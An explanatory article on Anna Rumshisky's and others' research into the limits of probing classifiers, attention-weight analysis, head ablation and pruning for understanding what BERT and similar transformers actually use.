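# Anna Rumshisky on the limits of probing and attention analysis for understanding transformers

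## BERT and the cautions in the 2020 survey

Anna Rumshisky is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, where she leads the Text Machine Lab, which works on natural language processing with a focus on interpreting language models. According to her staff profile, she received her doctorate from Brandeis University in 2009 and now directs UMass Lowell's Center for AI Computing Research.

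Between 2019 and 2023, Rumshisky and her co-authors published several papers on how far one can understand a language model by looking inside it. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers. To find out what a model has learned, researchers search those numbers for familiar things, such as parts of speech or the grammatical structure of a sentence, and they often find them. Rumshisky and her co-authors argued that finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it, and that the popular search tools have faults. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on a single model, BERT, states these cautions most broadly.

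### How BERT works

Google released BERT in 2018. It is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that also underlies current chatbots. A chatbot's transformer generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends only on the text before it. BERT instead processes a whole text at once and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, taking account of the words on both sides.

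BERT starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also adds a classification token, whose vector usually stands for the whole text, and a separator token between segments. Each token gets a starting vector that combines information about the token itself, its position and its segment. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller of the two original versions.

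Every layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all the tokens in the input, and the comparison gives a set of attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then builds a new vector for token i as a weighted sum of the values:

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

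If aᵢ₃ is 0.6, the third token's value vector has 60% of the weight in the new vector for token i. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, runs them through a small network, and passes the results to the next layer. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. The word "bank" has different representations in a text about rivers and a text about loans.

BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, it learns from plain text by predicting tokens that have been hidden at random and by predicting whether two sentences were next to each other in the original. In fine-tuning, an engineer adds one or more small layers on top and trains the model further on labelled examples of a single task. Many studies took their tasks from GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks that researchers used from 2018 on to score models. A typical task is to decide whether one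 sentence follows logically from another.

Rogers and colleagues described the usual expectation that pre-training gives a model general knowledge of language and fine-tuning teaches it to rely on the parts that help with the task. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning does this with the methods that most researchers used.

### Three ways to study it

The simplest method is the fill-in-the-blank test, which reuses BERT's pre-training exercise. A researcher writes "Cats like to chase ___" and checks which words BERT rates as likely. Yoav Goldberg used such tests on grammar in 2019 and found that BERT tends to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, even when another clause separates them or the sentence is nonsense. Allyson Ettinger tested BERT on who does what to whom, and it rated "to tip a waiter" above "to tip a chef", and both above "to tip a robin".

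Other researchers read the attention weights directly. If a head gives a large weight to a verb's object whenever it processes the verb, they may conclude that the head tracks objects. Kevin Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT whose weights alone could be used to match a pronoun or noun phrase with the earlier phrase it refers to, about as well as a system of handwritten rules. They also found that no single head contained a sentence's complete grammatical structure. Yongjie Lin and colleagues looked at subjects and verbs and found weights close to those of a head that spreads its attention evenly over the sentence.

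To probe BERT, a researcher leaves the model unchanged, feeds it sentences, collects the vectors from some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a label such as "noun" or "verb" from each vector. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the vectors contain information about that label. Probes recovered parts of speech, phrase boundaries and semantic roles from BERT, but had trouble with relations between distant parts of a sentence's structure.

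Probes became the standard tool. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 117 used probes according to the paper's table, or 122 according to its text. Only 58 examined components such as attention heads directly.

### The cautions and how they changed

Anna Rogers is the survey's first author and Rumshisky its last. Olga Kovaleva, the second, was Rumshisky's doctoral student, and a National Science Foundation award to Rumshisky paid for part of the work. The survey does not separate their views, so the cautions belong to all three. They posted a first version in February 2020 that drew on over 40 studies. The final version, published that December in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, covers more than 150.

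In the survey's best-known sentence on probes, Rogers and colleagues quote Ian Tenney and colleagues, who had probed BERT layer by layer in 2019: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Tenney and colleagues added that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove that the pattern is absent.

A probe is a separate classifier that the researcher trains on BERT's vectors after BERT itself has been trained. It can pick up any regularity in those vectors, including one that has no effect on BERT's output. Similarly, a reader can sometimes tell from the handwriting that a letter's writer was left-handed, but doesn't use that information to understand the letter.

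On syntax, the three authors went further than Tenney's remark, and the two versions of the survey differ. Both start from Ettinger's experiments, in which BERT's predictions did not change when the word order was shuffled, the sentence was cut short, or the subject and object were removed. Ettinger also found BERT insensitive to negation, a result that Rumshisky's group later retested with many more sentences. In the February version, the authors took the unchanged predictions to suggest that BERT's encoding of syntax "does not indicate that it actually relies on that knowledge".

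That sentence was gone by December. The final text says that BERT's knowledge of syntax may be incomplete, or that BERT may not need that knowledge for its tasks. Rumshisky and her co-authors think the second is more likely because of an experiment by Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić, who trained BERT to parse sentences (work out their grammatical structure) before fine-tuning it on other tasks. The extra training made little difference to its scores on those tasks.

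This position is more careful than the February one, since it allows that BERT might ignore scrambled word order simply because it hasn't learned enough syntax. The parsing experiment does not settle the matter, because extra training in syntax would also make little difference if BERT already had all the syntax it needed and was using it. That third possibility fits badly with Ettinger's results on shuffled sentences, so the authors' preference, which they state as such, seems reasonable on the evidence they had.

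A probe may also learn information that the model does not encode. Nelson Liu and colleagues had raised this problem in 2019, and Rogers and colleagues asked how far we are still relying on the original model if a more complex probe recovers more information. In the extreme case, a large network with enough labelled sentences could learn to parse from almost any vectors that identify the words, so its success would be little evidence about BERT.

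Rumshisky and her coauthors describe some ways around this. Zhiyong Wu and colleagues, for example, did not train a probe. They measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of each other word, and inferred the sentence's structure from those effects. They found some syntax, but it did not look much like the structures that linguists annotate. A probe trained on linguists' labels is unlikely to reveal that kind of mismatch, since it can only look for the categories in its training data.

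Elena Voita and Ivan Titov still used a probe, but their measure combines its size with the amount of data it needs to do well. A property that takes a large probe and many examples to extract gets a worse score than one that a small probe picks up quickly. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues approached the question through information theory. A vector that BERT computes from a sentence cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Probing should therefore measure how easily the information can be extracted rather than how much of it there is.

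Different methods also give conflicting results. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, does worse than BERT under one technique for extracting grammatical trees and better under another. The choice of linguistic theory behind the labels affects the results too. The survey's first version also described conflicting findings about where BERT handles basic grammar. Tenney and colleagues placed it in the early layers, while Liu and colleagues got their best results for parts of speech and phrase boundaries from the middle ones. Rumshisky and her coauthors concluded that a single test is not enough, though most studies ran only one.

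Attention weights are also harder to interpret than they seem. A weight alone doesn't show how much one word counts in the next vector for another, because the formula above multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. When Goro Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the product instead of the weight alone, the special tokens appeared less important. The model's depth also complicates interpretation. After the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes in information from other positions, and further processing follows each round of attention. Rogers and colleagues therefore wrote that the patterns in individual heads "do not provide a full picture".

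They had a similar complaint about studies that leave out the special tokens and look only at attention between words. Part of a sentence's structure might be in the vector of the classification marker, where a search among the words would miss it. They also observed that the attention diagrams in many papers usually support only qualitative analysis, often of cherry-picked examples, and warned readers not to take the diagrams as definitive evidence.

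### What BERT uses when it answers

Rumshisky and her co-authors mainly recommended studying what happens at inference time, while the model is producing an answer. Most papers had asked what BERT "knows", but far fewer, they wrote, had tried to discover "what knowledge actually gets used".

One promising method was amnesic probing, from Yanai Elazar and colleagues. It removes one kind of information, such as parts of speech, from BERT's vectors and then checks whether BERT gets worse at predicting hidden words. Removing parts of speech did make its predictions worse, so BERT had been relying on them. This result bears on the survey's other cautions because it shows that BERT uses some of the information that probes find, though finding out which takes an intervention.

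Another method was pruning, in which researchers remove parts of a model for as long as performance holds up, then examine what remains. Voita and colleagues pruned a translation transformer and found that the heads with syntactic and positional functions were the last to be removed. Rogers and Rumshisky studied pruning in BERT with Sai Prasanna. There, the surviving heads were not especially likely to have interpretable patterns, according to The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. Pruning whole heads by importance also left different parts of the model in place when the team repeated the fine-tuning from another starting point. The survey describes the evidence from the two studies as inconclusive because they used different models and methods.

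Rogers and colleagues point out a weakness of ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see whether performance drops. The method assumes that a given piece of knowledge sits in a given head or layer. If the knowledge is spread across the network or duplicated elsewhere, performance may hold up even though the model depends on that knowledge. They list their own group's 2019 experiment, which disabled heads that seemed to track meaning, among the studies with this limitation.

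### The survey and the two famous critiques

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often fail to explain a model's predictions. Rogers and colleagues describe the usual reading of attention weights as "currently debated" and cite four papers, including Jain and Wallace's and the reply to it by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter. They never say in the survey that attention is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what produced the model's output.

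Calling the debate open was fair, since Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) were still presenting both sides in December 2023, in a joint talk titled *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* The groups also have a personal link, since Kovaleva (2021) listed Wallace on the committee for a doctoral proposal under Rumshisky's supervision. That was in July 2021, after the survey came out, so it is not evidence that Wallace shaped the survey.

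The other critique, by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, also from 2019, proposed control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn random labels. It raises a concern similar to the survey's point about complex probes, but there is no documented influence. Neither version of the survey lists the paper, and the survey cites Liu and colleagues for the point about complexity.

Other researchers have cited the survey very widely, but they may not have adopted its cautions, since a paper can cite it just for background on BERT. Probes are popular among the studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, but that is weak evidence either way without knowing how many of those studies also tested whether the model used what the probe had found.

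Rumshisky's own views on interpretability are recorded in her joint papers. In one of them, *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the team traced toxic output from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to components in its early layers and then edited them. Toxic responses to a set of adversarial prompts fell from 62.86% to 28.61%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 78.18 to 106.06, so the edit also damaged other abilities. Deleting the components the team located gave a better balance between toxicity and quality than editing early layers at random, which is some evidence that the search had found parts the model was using.

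## Two attention heads that BERT could do without

As an example of knowledge that BERT has but may not use, Rogers and colleagues cited a finding from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which Rogers and Rumshisky co-authored. Kovaleva and colleagues had found two attention heads that seemed to track semantic roles, such as who is the buyer and who is the seller in a sale. When they disabled each head in turn, BERT's scores didn't fall.

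### Sorting the heads

The team used the smaller BERT, which has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. For an input of L tokens, each head produces L × L attention weights, one for every pair of tokens. An attention map shows these weights as a square picture.

The same five patterns recurred in the maps. In the vertical pattern, almost every token gives most of its weight to the classification and separator tokens. In the diagonal pattern, each token gives most of its weight to the token just before or after it. A third pattern mixes these two. In the block pattern, which appears when the input has two sentences, each token spreads its weight over its own sentence. The researchers called all other maps heterogeneous and thought these irregular maps were the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning.

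To estimate how common each pattern was, they labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on the labels, and ran it on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven GLUE tasks. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on MRPC, where the task is to classify whether two sentences are paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, which is the same task with pairs of questions from Quora.

Kovaleva and colleagues present these figures as upper bounds, since an irregular map need not follow any grammatical relation. But the true figures could be higher. English often puts related words side by side, so a head that links adjectives to their nouns could have a diagonal map and be left out of the count. Kovaleva and colleagues ran into this problem when their candidate heads for linking verbs to subjects, and nouns to pronouns, turned out to have diagonal maps.

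The 2020 survey, however, puts the heterogeneous share at "less than 50%" and concludes that most heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information. The 61% on QQP doesn't fit the survey's figure. It may be an average over tasks, but Rogers and colleagues don't describe it as one.

### Finding the two heads and disabling them

For semantic roles, the team used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which linguists have marked the participants in an event or state. They kept sentences of at most 12 tokens and dropped those where the linked words were less than two tokens apart, so that a head couldn't score well just by attending to neighbouring words. That left 473 sentences. For each head in pre-trained BERT, they took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over the sentences.

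Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated".

The authors call this "limited evidence", which is about right. They note that both heads scored above the 99th percentile of all heads, but if they took that percentile over the 144 averages, the top two heads would exceed it whatever their scores. The weights are more informative. If attention were spread evenly over a 12-token input, each token would get about 0.08. A weight of 0.2 is well above that, though most of the attention still goes to other tokens.

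To disable a head, they set all its weights to 1/L. The head's output for every token then becomes a plain average of the value vectors:

zᵢ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L) / L

With four tokens, for example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would all become 0.25. The head still passes information on, but it weights all tokens equally. The experiment therefore tests whether the learned weights matter, not whether BERT could perform well without that head's output.

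Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks. Disabling certain other heads raised scores, and the best gain for a task ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, to 1.2 points on MRPC. The largest gain came from disabling all 12 heads in the first layer, which raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered scores by up to 0.2 points.

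The 3.2-point gain on RTE is weak evidence that the first layer was doing harm. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so the gain amounts to about nine answers, and it is the best result from trying 12 layers on the same examples. Some layer would probably have come out ahead by luck. The result is still decent evidence that BERT can tolerate the change.

### Does BERT ignore semantic roles?

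Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that fine-tuned BERT "does not rely on this piece of semantic information". The survey makes a slightly weaker claim, that the result "suggests" the knowledge isn't used.

One problem is that GLUE may not require semantic roles. The 2019 paper has some evidence for this. The models for STS-B and RTE both relied on the same two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth (not the pair from the FrameNet experiment). The maps of these heads showed high weights on words that appeared in both sentences. A model that can do well by matching words has little need to work out who sold what to whom. It might still need that information for other tasks, including the fill-in-the-blank exercise on which BERT was originally trained. The team found the two role-tracking heads in pre-trained BERT but disabled them only after fine-tuning, so the experiment can't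 show whether the pre-trained model used them.

Another head may also hold the same information. The obvious candidate is the other head in the pair, because the experiment disabled only one at a time. If each head can make up for the loss of the other, BERT may perform well with either one disabled and still need the information they share. The survey acknowledges this weakness of ablation.

So BERT doesn't need the learned weights of either head, taken alone, for these GLUE tasks. The broader claim, that BERT doesn't rely on semantic roles, needs a different experiment. One could disable both heads together, or remove the role information from BERT's representations, and test the model on a task that requires knowing the roles.

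### Removing many heads at once

Pruning deals with part of the duplication problem. If two heads do the same job, removing one should make the other more important, so a method that repeatedly re-measures importance should keep the remaining head.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tried this on nine GLUE tasks. They attached a switch to each head and measured how strongly BERT's error responded to a small change in the switch:

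importance of head h = average of |∂(error) / ∂(switch h)|

They removed the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, along with the least important of the small networks that follow attention in each layer. Then they measured again and repeated the process as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They ran every task five times, with different random starting values for the layer added in fine-tuning.

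The surviving heads mostly differed between the five runs. If some heads held the linguistic knowledge that a task needs, the same ones should have survived each time. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low because most heads had low importance scores at any step, and the team could have removed any of these with about equal success.

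They then checked whether the heads that had survived all five runs of a task tended to have heterogeneous maps. The correlation was 0.015, practically zero. With Kobayashi's measure, which also takes the length of the vectors into account, it rose only to 0.025.

Two other results from the study bear on the two FrameNet heads. When the team pruned only heads, 22% of them remained, compared with 49% when they also pruned the small networks. A head's importance thus depends on what else is still in the model, and disabling one head in an otherwise intact BERT can easily fail to reveal it. The discarded parts weren't useless either. When the researchers built a network mostly from discarded heads and small networks and fine-tuned it again, it averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about level with older recurrent models.

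Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied a transformer that translates English and got a very different result. They first sorted its heads by function. A head counted as positional if its largest weight went to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. It counted as syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, clearly better than a rule that always guesses the most common distance between the two words. On film subtitles, for example, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the rule.

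They then trained the model further with a penalty for every head still switched on. For English to Russian, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the part that processes the English sentence, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. When 17 heads remained, those heads still covered every function the team had identified.

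The two studies conflict less than it seems. Prasanna and colleagues noticed that many of their important heads had diagonal maps, which positional heads produce. They counted such heads as having no interesting linguistic content, while Voita and colleagues counted them as interpretable. The studies still conflict over syntactic heads, and the different tasks may explain some of this. Translating into Russian requires knowing which noun is the subject, because Russian marks this with word endings, whereas a model can often spot a paraphrase without knowing. The training also differed, because Voita's team kept training the model while pruning it, which gave the remaining heads a chance to take over work from those being removed. Neither study rules out that BERT stores grammar in combinations of heads, as Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge.

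### Is attention an explanation?

All these studies treat a head's weights as a clue to what it does. Other researchers were using attention weights to explain individual answers, often by shading the words with the largest weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether those words are responsible for the output.

They worked mainly with recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, updating a vector at each word. A single attention layer then combined the vectors for all the words into one, and a final layer turned that into a prediction. They also tried a network that processes short stretches of text and a simpler model that processes each word separately. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

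In the first test, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two other rankings of importance. One used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. The other measured how much the output changed when they left the word out. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average match between attention and gradients in the recurrent models ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the dataset and the class. In the model that processes words separately, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

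In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost entirely different. Their best-known example is a scathing film review in which the model's largest weight was on "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model still rated the review as negative, with the same score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review changed its score by a median of only 0.006.

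One exception was when the model classified a patient as having diabetes based on hospital notes. Changing the attention weights did change that answer, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the disease.

Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose two words have the same value vector v, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The head's output is 0.9v + 0.1v = v. If the weights are swapped, the output is 0.1v + 0.9v, which is also v. A picture of the weights would now highlight the other word, but later parts of the model would receive the same vector from the head. Vectors in a real model are rarely identical, but a recurrent network mixes each word's vector with its surroundings, which can spread the same evidence over many words.

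Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found signs of this. They took models that classify reviews and questions by topic or rating, and set attention weights to zero, largest first, until the model changed its answer. In recurrent models they often had to remove a large share of the weights. They also tried removing weights in order of their gradients. In every model that took context into account, gradient order changed the answer sooner than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models that ignored context, they had to remove far fewer weights, and attention order did about as well as gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

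### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead replaced the weights for each text separately, using a random shuffle or an automated search. The average film review in their data has 179 words, each with its own weight. If the final score is a weighted sum of one number per word, the weights only have to satisfy two equations, one that makes them add up to 1 and one that keeps the score the same. That left Jain and Wallace 177 independent ways to adjust the weights, as long as none went below zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

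They ran four experiments on recurrent models. The first resembles the 1/L method, except that they trained the models with equal attention weights from the start. This made almost no difference on two news datasets (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets couldn't be used to test claims about attention. On diabetes, the score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second experiment, they trained the same model eight times from different random starts to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

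In the third experiment, they trained an entire model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

The fourth tested whether attention weights are useful to another model. In it, a simple network that sees each word in isolation had to use a fixed set of weights. The table gives the network's scores.

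| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four datasets and did equally well on the fourth, anemia. But this experiment has the same weakness as a probe. It shows that a second model can use the information in the weights, not that the first model reached its answer because of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist and warned researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what an explanation has to do. Attention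 may be good enough if an explanation should help a person see a plausible reason, but the case for it is much weaker if the explanation has to be faithful.

### Transformers and attention sinks

These findings don't automatically apply to BERT. Jain and Wallace also tried the transformer's formula for computing weights and got similar results, but still in models with one attention layer. BERT has 144 heads, and changing the weights in an early layer changes the vectors from which later layers compute theirs. Each layer also has a path that carries vectors around the attention heads. The problem could be worse in a transformer because its layers repeatedly mix information from different words, but that needs testing.

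A few researchers have tested it. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) covers recurrent and transformer-based models, with a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero. The match between attention and other measures of importance got worse, though one might expect the few words left to be the important ones. *Order in the Court* (2021) casts doubt on this kind of comparison, because methods for explaining models often disagree with one another. When attention matches gradients poorly, as in Jain and Wallace's first test, we can't tell from that which of the two is wrong.

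BERT's special tokens are another reason for caution. According to the survey, Kevin Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's early layers attend most to the classification token, those in the middle layers to the separator, and those in the last layers to full stops and commas. From the fifth layer on, the separator gets more attention but matters less to BERT's predictions. Clark's team suggested that a head attends to the separator when the text lacks the pattern the head responds to. In newer models that generate text, the first token often plays a similar role, and researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

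Sinks are likely because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model. With the usual formula, heads that missed the relevant token had to focus on irrelevant ones, which made the attention maps noisy. A variant that lets the weights add up to less than 1 reduced the problem. A large weight on a separator or first token may therefore be there only because the head had to put it somewhere, and it would then be misleading to read it as a reason for the output.

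Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and highlights the sentences with the largest attention weights. Its designers side with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but they also remove the highlighted sentences and check whether the prediction changes. This is better than relying on the highlighting alone, though it can still miss evidence that appears in several sentences.

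Later research on individual heads tends to support the survey's warning. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) accepts that heads specialize and that many of them are expendable. It also cites 2025 work by Nam and colleagues, who learned a switch for each head and found that a head's contribution can depend on the context and on the other heads. If that also holds for BERT, disabling the two FrameNet heads one at a time could not have settled whether the model uses what they track.

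## A part-of-speech probe that could also learn random labels

When a probe predicts parts of speech well, two questions are easy to confuse: whether the probe extracted the parts of speech from the model's representations or learned to work them out itself, and whether the model uses them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Rumshisky and her co-authors focus mostly on the second, although their survey touches on the first in its remark about complex probes.

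### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task that has nothing to do with grammar. They randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have annotated. They chose common tags more often so that the mix of labels resembled the real one. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so if they assigned "ran" the tag for determiners, it was labeled a determiner in every sentence.

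Knowing grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to work out from a vector which word it came from, and then remember that word's label. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also appeared in its training data. Hewitt and Liang subtract its score on this control task from its score on the real one:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

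They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text with recurrent networks and has two layers that take context into account. The simplest probe was linear. It computed a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector for each tag and picked the tag with the highest sum. A more powerful probe had a hidden layer, which let it combine features. These are the results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
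|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random labels. Its 97.3% is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorize this much could score well by remembering each word's usual part of speech. Almost all of the extra capacity was unnecessary, since a probe with ten hidden units did about as well. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't help (selectivity was 4.1). Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right, so choosing a simple probe doesn't remove the problem.

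The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate clues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural, into a distinction that ELMo had not made.

### Which layer is better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify each word and use that as a clue.

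They also tried an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. With a 1,000-unit probe, it scored 97.1% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for ELMo's second layer. The selectivity scores were further apart, at 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

The reversal between the two trained layers is weaker than it looks, though. The second layer's selectivity is higher only because the linear probe's accuracy on random labels fell by six points, to 65.2%, which means words are harder to identify from that layer. The probe may have relied on something more grammatical to reach 96.6%, but selectivity can't show this directly. Hewitt and Liang offer it as an alternative hypothesis, which seems right.

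### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as a way to measure how much a representation R reveals about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing its vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average error, measured in bits, is never lower. Any probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure, so Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a "false dichotomy".

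They also objected to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always gets the same label, so a look-up table is the best possible probe. People have to memorize words to learn a language, so it's odd to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT's vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the plain text does, and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. Their argument works if the goal is to measure information, but most researchers want to know what a model has done with a sentence.

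They ran into the same difficulty in their experiments. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory BERT can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText, yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower (in Telugu by only 0.1%), probably because their probes couldn't learn to extract all the information from limited training data. They recommend studying how easily information can be extracted instead, which is close to the reason many people preferred simple probes to begin with.

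The same experiments suggest that parts of speech are a poor test case. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.39 with fastText vectors and 0.23 with BERT. Most of the information about the tag is in the word itself, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has used context.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice knows every word's label, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe to predict them, and then she only has to send enough to make up for its errors. But Bob needs the probe too, so its cost counts:

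description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

In another version, Alice sends the labels in batches without sending the probe. After each batch, she and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next batch. If the labels follow a clear pattern, the probes learn it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. The two versions gave similar results. The lengths below are for the first version, in thousands of bits.

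| ELMo layer | Accuracy: parts of speech | Accuracy: random labels | Length: parts of speech | Length: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

The probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones when it used the word vectors, which don't depend on context. Description length still distinguishes the two tasks, because the random labels took far more bits. ELMo's first layer again had a shorter description length than the second, at 85 against 103.

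The data agree with Hewitt and Liang despite the apparent contradiction, because the ranking of the layers depends on whether one subtracts the control task. If we subtract the length for parts of speech from the length for random labels, the second layer scores higher, 509 to 385. The plain length seems the better guide to which layer makes parts of speech easier to find, since the subtraction also gives a layer a higher score for making words hard to identify.

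### When the control task needs the model

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, because no model encodes random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*. They turned the probing task into a question for a small version of GPT-2 instead of adding a classifier. They left the model unchanged and trained only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the question to steer GPT-2 towards the right label.

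The prompt scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels, so its selectivity was 19.80. Selectivity was 40.81 for a linear probe and 24.43 for a probe with hidden layers. The prompt was the worst of the three by Hewitt and Liang's measure.

The team then replaced GPT-2's parameters with random ones. The prompt's accuracy on random labels fell to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% from always guessing the most common label. If the prompt had learned the control task by itself, its accuracy should have been about the same without a trained model. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representations as well as the probe.

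The poor results on the random model only partly support Li and colleagues' view that prompts learn little by themselves. A prompt works by steering the model, and a model with random parameters may be impossible to steer. With the trained GPT-2, the prompt did learn about three quarters of an arbitrary list of labels. Researchers can still use control tasks to check whether a probe has room to memorize, but selectivity isn't a clean measure of how much of a result comes from the model.

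### Erasing information to see whether BERT uses it

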